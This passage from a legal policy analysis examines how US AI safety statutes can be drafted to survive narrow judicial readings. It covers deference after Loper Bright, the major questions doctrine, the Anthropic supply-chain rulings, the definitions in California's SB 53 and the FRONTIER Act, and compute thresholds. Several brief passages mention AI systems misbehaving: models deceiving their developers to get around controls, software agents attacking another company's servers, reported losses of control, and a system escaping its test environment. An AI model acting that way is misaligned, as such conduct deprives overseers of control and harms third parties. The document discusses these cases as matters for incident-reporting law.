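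These figures allow a rough estimate of N, the chance that a court narrows the duty. Stiglitz argues that almost every important regulation ends up in court, since a rule that costs an industry $100 million a year is worth fighting even at very poor odds. If a lawsuit is certain, the loss rates in the table would make N about 0.45 where the court chooses the best reading itself and 0.11 where it finds a delegation. The labels exaggerate that gap, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.25 is a more cautious guess. With the earlier federal values of 0.15 for repair and 0.6 for obedience, that fall would raise the duty's chance of survival from 0.64 to 0.77. Doubling the chance of repair instead would add less than four points.

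### Power plants and the major questions doctrine

The tobacco ruling of 2000 helped create the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear words from Congress before it can claim very large powers. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had mostly looked at what a plant could do on its own site, such as burning fuel more efficiently. In 2015 it decided that the best system for carbon dioxide included producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar power, and it set limits that coal plants could not meet just by running more cleanly.

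The plan never took effect because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. In 2022, six justices rejected its legal basis. Roberts accepted that the dictionary meaning of "system" could cover the plan. But he objected that the EPA was claiming power to reshape the national electricity supply under a little-used section, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress chooses broad words so that agencies can deal with unforeseen problems. She added that nobody disputed that shifting to cleaner sources was the most effective way to cut these emissions.

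Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act less than seven weeks later. The act subsidised clean energy and defined carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases as air pollutants in several new Clean Air Act programmes, but it did not restore the power that the EPA had lost. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's sixty-vote threshold but largely excludes provisions that only regulate. A sponsor of an AI bill could face the same limit, with enough votes to fund safety research but not to restore an agency's authority.

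An agency that wants less power can also use the doctrine. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its emission limits on cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act does not clearly authorise it to address global climate change. States and environmental groups have sued. The repeal shows a second danger in a vague grant of power, since a later administration can cite the vagueness as a reason to stop regulating.

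### Tariffs and the word "regulate"

A 1977 emergency statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump relied on those words in 2025 to impose tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices struck the tariffs down but disagreed about the reasons.

All six relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. The statute lists nine things the President may do, such as block and prohibit, and never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it says so and normally adds limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day time limit.

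Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also applied the major questions doctrine. They pointed to the huge sums at stake and noted that no president had used the statute for tariffs in almost fifty years. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary. It could still get six votes in a case about domestic AI regulation. The three dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had all joined the *West Virginia* opinion, and Kavanaugh's dissent argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

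A duty to report incidents carries a low risk under this doctrine because it costs little and resembles duties in many other industries. A power to license or block frontier models would be new and would affect some of the country's largest companies, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. The tariff ruling also suggests that an agency with power to "regulate" AI developers could not fund itself by charging them a levy unless the statute said so.

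### How much power Congress may hand over

Naming a power in a statute does not help if the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate it. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission. The challengers argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given the agency its taxing power, with no limit on how much it could raise.

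The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Under its longstanding test, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The statute calls for contributions "sufficient" to support the fund's programmes. Kagan, writing for the majority, read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the Commission may not collect more than the programmes need. Congress had also described which services deserve support. A private company helps calculate the payments, which the majority accepted because the Commission makes the final decision.

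Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent that a tax with no fixed rate or cap leaves the real choice to the agency. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, so the risk for an AI statute is low. The risk grows with the agency's power, since the justices expect more guidance from Congress when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy. An oversight fee on AI developers would be safest if the statute expressly authorised it and limited it to the amount sufficient to run named programmes.

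### The conflicting rulings on Anthropic

In 2026 two courts considered how much discretion the Pentagon has over an AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon acted under two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits.

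The first statute defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, set that designation aside. The judge read the definition as covering covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The government asked for the greatest deference, arguing that predicting such risks is its special expertise. The judge answered that even "maximum deference" could not make up for a record with nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

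The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Before making a designation, the Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that conclusion in his notices but didn't discuss any alternatives. The risk assessment came from the official negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assign it to another office. The judge also found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments.

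A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. When the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it had contrasted the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

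Differences in the statutes' wording may explain part of the conflict. The second statute, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the first requires an "adversary". The judges also differed over how far to trust an official's prediction about AI. The California judge treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access its models once the military has installed them. The Washington majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

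An AI safety agency would also make predictions that nobody can fully prove, for example that a model will help terrorists. The California ruling suggests that judges can enforce a definition and a short list of required findings, even on a subject where they would rather defer. These requirements protect companies from an official with a grudge, but they can also cause an honest agency to lose in court if it acts in a hurry. Congress should therefore require only findings that the agency could write down within days.

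### One weak clause in three stronger forms

Suppose that the invented AI Act contains only this delegation: "The Agency may issue regulations to carry out this Act." A judge would then decide independently what "deployed" means, and the agency would win perhaps half the time. Three replacements would improve its position, each for a different purpose:

- **Defining a term:** "For the reporting duty, 'deployed' has the meaning that the Agency gives it by regulation, which must include use by the developer's own staff or software agents."
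- **Filling in details:** "The Agency shall specify the form, contents and timing of incident reports, and may add types of incident that pose a comparable danger to the public."
- **Exercising judgement:** "If the Agency finds in writing, on the evidence before it, that a frontier model poses a substantial risk of mass casualties, it may suspend the model's deployment for up to 60 days or impose any lesser condition that it judges reasonable, having considered the cost."

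| Test | Defining "deployed" | Adding reporting details | Suspending a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loper Bright* | Strong, because Congress has handed over the meaning | Strong on form and timing; a judge may decide what "comparable" allows | Good, because "judges reasonable" gives room, though a court would check the reasons |
| *West Virginia* and *Learning Resources* | Low risk while the term triggers only reports | Low risk | High stakes, but the clause names the power and limits it |
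| *Consumers' Research* | Probably safe; a stated purpose would help | Safe, because the existing list of incidents guides the agency | Safe, because the clause sets a purpose, a required finding and a time limit |
| The California ruling on Anthropic | Few findings for a court to examine | A court could ask for evidence of danger | A court would look for evidence behind the finding |

The opening words of the first clause, "For the reporting duty", limit the definition to that duty. If Congress later used the same definition for a power to block releases, the agency's choice of meaning would have large economic effects, and a developer could challenge it under the major questions doctrine. The requirement to include internal use stops a future administration from adopting a definition so narrow that the duty has no effect. The word "cost" in the last clause addresses *Michigan v. EPA*.

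None of this would have saved the EPA's plan for power plants unless Congress had been willing to write "shift generation away from coal" into the statute. Sponsors sometimes choose vague words because clear ones would lose votes, but courts may now give vague words very little weight when the power at stake is large.

### Whether Congress should delegate less

Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired a working group of twenty Republican senators on the end of *Chevron*, although its report gives only his views. Schmitt wants Congress to write detailed laws itself "rather than outsourcing that responsibility" to unelected officials. He also urges Congress to cut agencies' funding and cancel recent regulations, and urges conservative lawyers to reopen cases that agencies won under *Chevron*. The group asked 101 agencies how they were adapting to *Loper Bright*. Twenty did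 not reply, and Schmitt concludes that no agency had prepared adequately.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, puts more emphasis on giving Congress the staff and expertise to draft clear delegations. Vague statutes are a mistake under both approaches, but the approaches differ on what Congress should do when it cannot know the details in advance.

Two recent disputes support Schmitt's concern, although both involve an administration that he praises. A president used two words in a 1977 law to tax most imports, and a defence secretary used a law against sabotage in a contract dispute. More detailed laws would leave less room for such uses. But the details that matter for AI change within months, and Congress has only about a 15% chance of overriding a ruling even over ten years. Schmitt doubts that even his own reforms can get the sixty votes they need in the Senate. If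 Congress struggles to pass one bill on agencies, it is unlikely to update a list of AI tests every year. Schmitt's approach therefore suits only the parts of an AI law that change slowly.

### Writing deference into a statute

Congress could override *Loper Bright* by amending the 1946 Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill in 2024 to restore *Chevron* for all agencies, but it did not pass. A year earlier, the House had passed a Republican bill that would have done the opposite by requiring courts to decide legal questions afresh. With the parties this far apart, a general override is unlikely for years. Courts might also strike it down. Justice Thomas wrote separately in *Loper Bright* that *Chevron* deference violates the separation of powers, although the majority did not base its decision on that.

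Congress could instead tell courts how to treat one agency's readings of one Act. It did something similar in 2010, when it listed what judges should consider in reviewing a bank regulator's decisions about whether federal law displaces state law. But that list is close to the *Skidmore* factors, which made little difference in Goodwin and Holm's cases. A stronger clause, requiring courts to accept any reasonable reading by the AI agency, would raise the constitutional objection and make the bill easier for opponents to attack. Giving the agency power to define the few terms most likely to end up in court would provide most of the same benefit, and the *Loper Bright* majority approved that method.

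## Writing terms that courts are less likely to cut back

A delegation clause protects only the words that Congress lets the agency define. Judges interpret the rest of the statute. They can draw on hundreds of canons of interpretation, but five methods of reading seem especially likely to narrow a duty on AI developers, and a drafter can prepare for each of them.

### Five methods of narrow reading

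Judges usually begin with a word's ordinary meaning, often taken from a dictionary. The standard protection is to define the word in the statute, and courts normally follow that definition even when the result is harsh. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), all nine justices held that a 2010 finance law did not protect an employee who reported wrongdoing only inside his company, because the law defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

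Courts are less likely to apply a definition as written when it strays far from everyday usage. A 1998 statute defined "chemical weapon" so broadly that it covered almost any toxic chemical used to hurt someone. Prosecutors used it to charge a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox, giving the rival a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), six justices refused to apply the definition literally, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe her act as using a chemical weapon. Instead of defining "deployed" to include a company's own tests, a drafter could avoid this problem by defining a term with no everyday meaning, such as "covered use".

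Judges also interpret a general word by the words listed beside it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had told his crew to throw undersized fish overboard so that officials could not use them as evidence. He was charged with destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Four justices thought the phrase covered only objects that store information, as records and documents do, and Justice Alito cast the fifth vote to overturn the conviction. The four dissenters pointed out that a fish is a tangible object. A developer with a duty to protect "model weights, source code and other assets" could similarly argue that the duty does not cover staff passwords. The drafter can give each important item its own numbered paragraph and add "whether or not similar to the items above" to the general one.

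Third, courts can narrow a term by drawing inferences from different wording elsewhere in the Act. In the invented case, the court excused the company partly because another section used the phrase "deployed to users". Preventing this is easy, if tedious. The Act should have one definition of the term for the whole text, and somebody should search for every use of the word and its variants before the final vote.

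Lenity, the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, can also affect civil duties. If a crime and a civil duty share a definition, it must mean the same thing in both, and the Supreme Court said in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) that lenity then applies in either setting. Suppose Congress made it a crime to conceal a "serious safety incident" and used the same definition for the ordinary reporting duty. If the definition were unclear, a court could then read it narrowly even in a civil case about reporting. Defining the crime separately, for example as knowingly giving the agency false information, would be safer.

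Finally, judges who see a possible constitutional problem often choose the reading that avoids it, as the majority did in the 2026 voting rights case. They have less reason to do so if the statute already contains the limit they would otherwise add. For instance, a disclosure duty could state that no developer has to publish trade secrets or an opinion on a political question.

### What congressional drafters know about these rules

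Judges often justify the canons by saying that Congress knows them, or at least writes laws in line with them. Gluck and Bressman (2013) tested this by interviewing 137 congressional staff members in 2011 and 2012. Nearly all were lawyers who drafted bills for one of 26 committees or in the nonpartisan drafting offices of the House and Senate.

| Rule that courts apply | What the drafters said |
|---|---|
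| A word has the same meaning throughout an Act | More than 93% called this the goal, but 74% said bills that bundle several subjects are less consistent |
| A word has the same meaning in unrelated statutes | 9% said drafters often or always intend this |
| Every word adds something | 62% knew the rule by name; 63% said it applies only sometimes or rarely |
| Words in a list take meaning from each other | 71% said such words always or often relate; 85% did not know the Latin name, *noscitur a sociis* |
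| Dictionaries show what a word means | Over half said drafters never or rarely use them |
| Unclear criminal statutes favour the defendant | 35% of those who had worked on criminal bills knew lenity by name |
| Courts choose readings that avoid constitutional doubt | 25% of the 67 people asked had heard of this |
| Unclear federal statutes leave state law in place | 6% expected courts to rule this way |

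Drafters and judges roughly agree about lists but disagree about consistency, redundancy and dictionaries. The drafters knew that courts expect consistency but said they could not supply it, because committees work as "islands" and party leaders then join their texts into one bill. Nourse (2014), in *Overrides*, calls the assumption that the whole federal code is consistent "wildly unrealistic".

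Less obviously, redundant words can narrow a statute. One statute covered "medical service providers", and its drafters later added "hospitals" to reassure the hospitals' supporters. As Gluck and Bressman point out, a court could infer that "medical service providers" does not include hospitals, and so exclude them from any section that doesn't name them. An AI bill faces the same risk if a worried senator gets "including open-weight models" added to one section. The drafter should put the phrase in the general definition instead.

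The survey's participants were volunteers who made up about a fifth of the relevant staff, and they seem to have been older than their colleagues and to have attended higher-ranked law schools. These differences probably make drafters look better informed than they are. Manning (2015) accepts that the findings are illuminating but argues that they do not overcome the old doubt about whether a legislature has a single intention for judges to discover. That debate is about how judges should read statutes, but someone drafting a bill has to plan for how judges actually read them, whether or not the canons describe Congress accurately.

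Agency staff may follow the courts' habits more closely. In a survey of officials who draft regulations, *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation*, 89% said they interpreted statutes using the rule that a word has the same meaning throughout an Act, though only 39% said they used dictionaries. If they draft rules the way they interpret statutes, this is another small reason to let an agency draft the technical definitions.

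### A definition tied to one technique

Around 1990, telemarketers used machines that dialled numbers at random or in order, which could tie up hospital and emergency lines. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricted calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system". It defined this as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers and then dial them. The part about storing and producing ended with the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". Callers later switched to stored lists of customers' numbers, but SCOTUSblog notes that the definition stayed the same despite dramatic changes in the technology.

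In the case that tested it, Facebook kept texting Noah Duguid about logins to an account he had never opened, and he could not make the messages stop (Justia, *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, 2021). The penalty can reach $1,500 per call. Facebook's system sent its alerts to stored numbers and did not need a number generator. Duguid argued that the generator requirement applied only to equipment that "produces" numbers, so any machine that stores numbers and dials them automatically was covered.

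All nine justices ruled for Facebook. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules for Facebook in dispute over texts*, eight joined an opinion holding that equipment must use a generator either to store numbers or to produce them. They relied on the grammar rule that a phrase at the end of a parallel list normally applies to the whole list. They also worried that Duguid's reading would cover every smartphone. Alito agreed with the result but warned against relying on the grammar rule, giving as one counterexample a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet". Congress could have prevented the dispute by using numbered paragraphs.

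The ruling left most newer equipment outside the definition. Some plaintiffs then argued that a system qualifies if it uses a number generator to decide the order in which it calls the numbers on a list. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the equipment must generate the telephone numbers themselves.

Another part of the same Act has been much easier to apply to new technology. It restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", a term that describes what a person hears, not how the machine works. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission applied that term to AI-generated voices without new legislation.

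### One phrase in the computer crime statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer, meaning they use permitted access to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. Police rules allowed searches only for police work.

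In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), six justices held that Van Buren had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They read the word "so" as referring to the method just described, using a computer that one may access. On that reading, a person who may open a file with his own login commits no crime under the Act by opening it for a bad reason. The three dissenters replied that permission normally depends on purpose. For example, a valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride.

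The majority in *Van Buren* supported its narrow reading by noting that the broader one could have made criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer. It said it did not need lenity because the text already favoured the defendant. Still, the case suggests that if a very broad rule would produce absurd results in trivial cases, a court may narrow it so far that it no longer covers the central ones. A drafter can reduce that risk by expressly exempting the trivial cases.

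Congress appears not to have changed either definition in the five years since. After *Duguid*, members promised and introduced bills to widen the telephone law, but none passed. Three months after *Duguid*, Florida widened its state law to cover automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Many lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and", which removed much of the added coverage.

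### The definitions in California and New York

Because New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, most of the same arguments would arise in both states. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

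The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws require the harm to arise from a "single incident", words that the Great American AI Act leaves out. Suppose criminals use a model to poison water supplies in six cities over a month, and ten people die in each. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that these were six incidents, each far below the threshold.

The first of the four critical safety incidents on California's list is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Under the grammar rule in *Duguid*, the quoted phrase applies to all three acts, so a foreign spy could steal the weights without the developer having to report it, as long as nobody got hurt. Under *Van Buren*, if an engineer copies the weights for a rival, the developer could also say that no access was unauthorised, because the engineer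 may have had permission to open the files.

The second item is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is "loss of control" that causes death or injury, but the statute does not define the term. A developer whose agents had attacked another company could claim that it never lost control, because it could have switched off the servers at any time. The fourth item covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This item does not require injury, but it excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to produce such behavior.

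In the invented case, nobody was hurt and the damage to the other firm's servers was presumably far below $1 billion, so California's law would require a report only if the software agents had deceived the developer in the way just described. No court would have to narrow anything to reach that result. Tighter wording could close these gaps:

- For catastrophic risk, "one incident, or a series of incidents with a common cause".
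- For theft of weights, a separate paragraph with no injury requirement, which expressly includes copying by people whose logins let them open the files.
- For loss of control, "an action by a model, or by a software agent running on it, that exceeds the limits set by the developer and affects another person's property or systems, even if the developer could have switched the model off".

These changes would also produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has had more than 80 alleged losses of control, and an agency could struggle to study a full report on each. A brief quarterly list might be enough for minor cases. The law also may not have passed without the harm requirement.

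### Numerical, functional and combined definitions

A numerical threshold is hard for a court to narrow, because no judge can read 10²⁶ as 10²⁷. Parties argue instead about what counts toward it. California's law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. It does not expressly address whether the computing used to create artificial training data counts, and that computing can be considerable.

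The larger weakness of a computing threshold, which also undid the telephone law, is that it describes one way of making a capable model. The DeepSeek base model, which cost too little for California's vetoed bill to have covered it, would also fall below the current threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's model had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

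A functional definition describes what a model can do. It adapts better to new methods, but it depends on tests and on words such as "substantial", which give courts more room to narrow it. It also gives developers less notice, since they may not know whether the law covers a model until they finish testing it.

| Definition | A model it would miss | Likely argument in court |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical: trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | An efficient model like DeepSeek's, or a small one trained to imitate a larger one | Which computing counts |
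| Functional: can give an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen | One that fails the developer's test but succeeds once users connect it to better search tools | What "substantial" means, and whether the test was fair |
| Combined with "and" | A dangerous model just below the number | Both of the above, and the developer needs to win only one |
| Combined with "or" | A small model used only inside a company, so that nobody outside learns what it can do | Whether the functional half gives fair notice |

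A definition that covers models meeting either a compute threshold or a capability test leaves the smallest gap in coverage. The EU's AI Act does roughly this. It presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models trained with less computation if they have similar capabilities. The first version of New York's law instead added models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

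To address the notice problem, an American statute could apply the functional half of its definition only after the agency has told the developer in writing that its model qualifies. The statute would still need to include a power to update the numerical threshold.

### How free-speech claims limit disclosure duties

When a company challenges a disclosure law under the First Amendment, the outcome depends heavily on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

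- Strict scrutiny is the normal test for laws that dictate what somebody must say. The state has to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the mildest. Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures need only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest, provided that the burden is not undue.

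xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 shows how a judge chooses between them. The "high-level summary" of training data that the statute requires must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether they contain personal information. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the judge treated this as disclosure to the public, as distinct from a report to the government. Under a 2025 appeals court decision, direct disclosure generally faces strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech.

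The judge thought it probably counted, because the summaries help customers choose between models. Long extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was inclined to use the milder *Zauderer* test but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the parties had produced evidence on how useful the summaries are and whether the law requires too much.

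The statute's drafting affected several of the arguments. The judge conceded that "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but thought the list of topics made it clear enough. The statute also refers to data used in "training" and data used in "development", and he left open whether these differ. xAI claimed that California's real aim was to root out biased data, quoting a supporter's statement from the legislature's analysis of the bill. The judge gave the statement little weight because no legislator had said it and it was not in the statute. If the legislature had put the same words in a formal finding, they could have helped xAI considerably.

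On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could affect other transparency laws, including future ones.

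The same appeals court strongly hinted at which disclosure duties are likely to survive when a divided panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws on 9 November. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes three results. Large companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these facts matter to investors. A duty to report emissions from suppliers and customers is probably unconstitutional, because it concerns other people's conduct. A separate law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk is also probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

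AB 2013 looks fairly safe under this division, since it asks for facts about a company's own product. SB 53's incident reports are also mostly factual, and they go to the government. Its published assessments of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, because a developer has to predict what its model might do and decide which dangers are serious. California can answer that the assessments concern the developer's own product and that developers largely choose their own methods. Catastrophic AI risk is also less partisan than climate change, though that may not last.

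A drafter can reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish the tests they ran, the results, and the safeguards they put in place. Developers could give their predictions to the agency in confidence. This fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask for facts instead of judgements and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. But the public would not see the developer's own opinion of how dangerous its model is, which may be the most useful part of the report.

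The state also needs evidence that a disclosure works. In the climate case, the judges accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions had reduced those emissions by about 7% to 8%. They rejected California's claim that the law prevented misleading statements, because the record did not support it.

### Clauses about how to read the statute

Legislatures often add clauses on an Act's purpose, how to read it, or what should happen if part of it fails. Courts have treated these clauses unevenly.

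Courts can use a legislature's findings to protect a law or to strike it down. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress found that the duty to buy health insurance was "essential" to working insurance markets. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court relied partly on that finding when it read an awkward phrase generously and saved insurance subsidies in 34 states. Three years later, a federal judge in Texas held that the duty had become unconstitutional and used the same finding to strike down the entire Act. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2021 because the challengers had no right to sue. A sponsor should therefore describe the danger that each duty addresses without calling any one duty essential.

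A general rule of construction gives limited protection against narrow readings. In the federal racketeering law of 1970, Congress told courts to read the statute liberally. The Supreme Court cited that instruction in 1985 when it refused to restrict private lawsuits. But in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the Court said the clause could not extend the law to new purposes, and it cut back the liability of outside accountants. The rule of construction in the 2008 disability law worked better, but it came with detailed provisions on the points in dispute. A specific instruction should work better than a general one, for example: "The reference to users in section 8 does not limit the meaning of covered use in section 5."

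A severability clause asks courts to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down part of it. In 2015 Congress exempted calls that collect debts owed to the government from the telephone law's ban on automated calls to mobile phones. Political consultants argued that the exemption favoured some speech over other speech, and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court found the exemption unconstitutional, but seven justices voted to remove only the exemption and keep the ban, relying partly on a severability clause.

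Severability was less clear in the climate case, and the appeals court sent the question back to the trial judge. If he finds that the duty on suppliers' emissions is inseparable from the rest, WilmerHale warns, the valid duties could fall with it. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically and functionally separate, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest without it. A severability clause helps with the last question. The drafter can settle the others by putting each risky duty in its own section and making sure no other section relies on it.

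A fallback clause goes further by setting out a replacement. Congress used one in the Balanced Budget Act of 1985, which let the Comptroller General decide on automatic spending cuts. Its sponsors expected a challenge, so they provided that if courts rejected this arrangement, the cuts would need a vote of Congress to take effect. The Supreme Court rejected the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) and applied the fallback instead of guessing how much of the Act should survive. Congress voted within weeks to confirm that year's cuts.

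An AI statute could likewise require developers to send their risk assessments to the agency in confidence if a court blocks the duty to publish them. Fallback clauses are rare, so one successful example is weak evidence. A judge may also find it easier to strike down the main duty when a milder one would replace it, so the fallback should be a duty that the sponsors would have accepted at the start and that raises no serious free-speech question of its own.

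## Checking a real bill: the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026. It turned the frontier safety part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, into a formal bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress and may explain some of the drafting errors below.

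The sponsors gave their reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted oversight to focus on the largest developers. Lori Trahan and Scott Peters, both Democrats, emphasized having a single national standard instead of fifty state ones. Erin Houchin, a Republican, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass this Congress. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

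The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report when deploying a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
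| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessments |

### Which models the bill covers

A frontier model must exceed the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations and be a foundation model, a term that covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The sponsors probably added those words to show that Congress has the constitutional power to regulate, but the words also let developers argue that the bill doesn't cover a model that hasn't been made available or used in such commerce.

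The defendant in *Jones v. United States* (2000) had thrown a petrol bomb into his cousin's house. The federal arson statute covered buildings "used in" interstate commerce or in an activity affecting it, and prosecutors pointed to the house's out-of-state mortgage, insurance and gas supply. All nine justices held that "used" meant active use for a commercial purpose, so the statute didn't cover the house. A company still testing a model could argue that it isn't yet using the model in commerce. If a court agreed, the model would fall outside every duty in the bill, as unreleased models did in the invented case about "deployed".

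The government would have a good reply, because section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, and that power would achieve little if an internal model could not be a frontier model. Adding one sentence to the bill would make this argument unnecessary: "A foundation model includes a model in training, in testing or in use only by its developer, if the developer's business affects interstate or foreign commerce."

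The rule for counting computation has a less visible defect. It covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) But the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they fit that definition.

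Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning before release. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The developer could argue that only the first figure counts because it had not yet deployed the model when it did the reinforcement learning. The bill should instead count "all computation used to train the model or to produce its training data, at any stage".

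### A more capable model below the threshold

Even a perfect count of computation doesn't measure ability. The following example uses made-up values and the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. In it, the newer developer's methods need a third as much computation to reach the same performance.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 500 billion |
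| Training tokens | 37 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Operations | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Computation the older methods would need for the same performance | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Is it a frontier model? | Yes | No |

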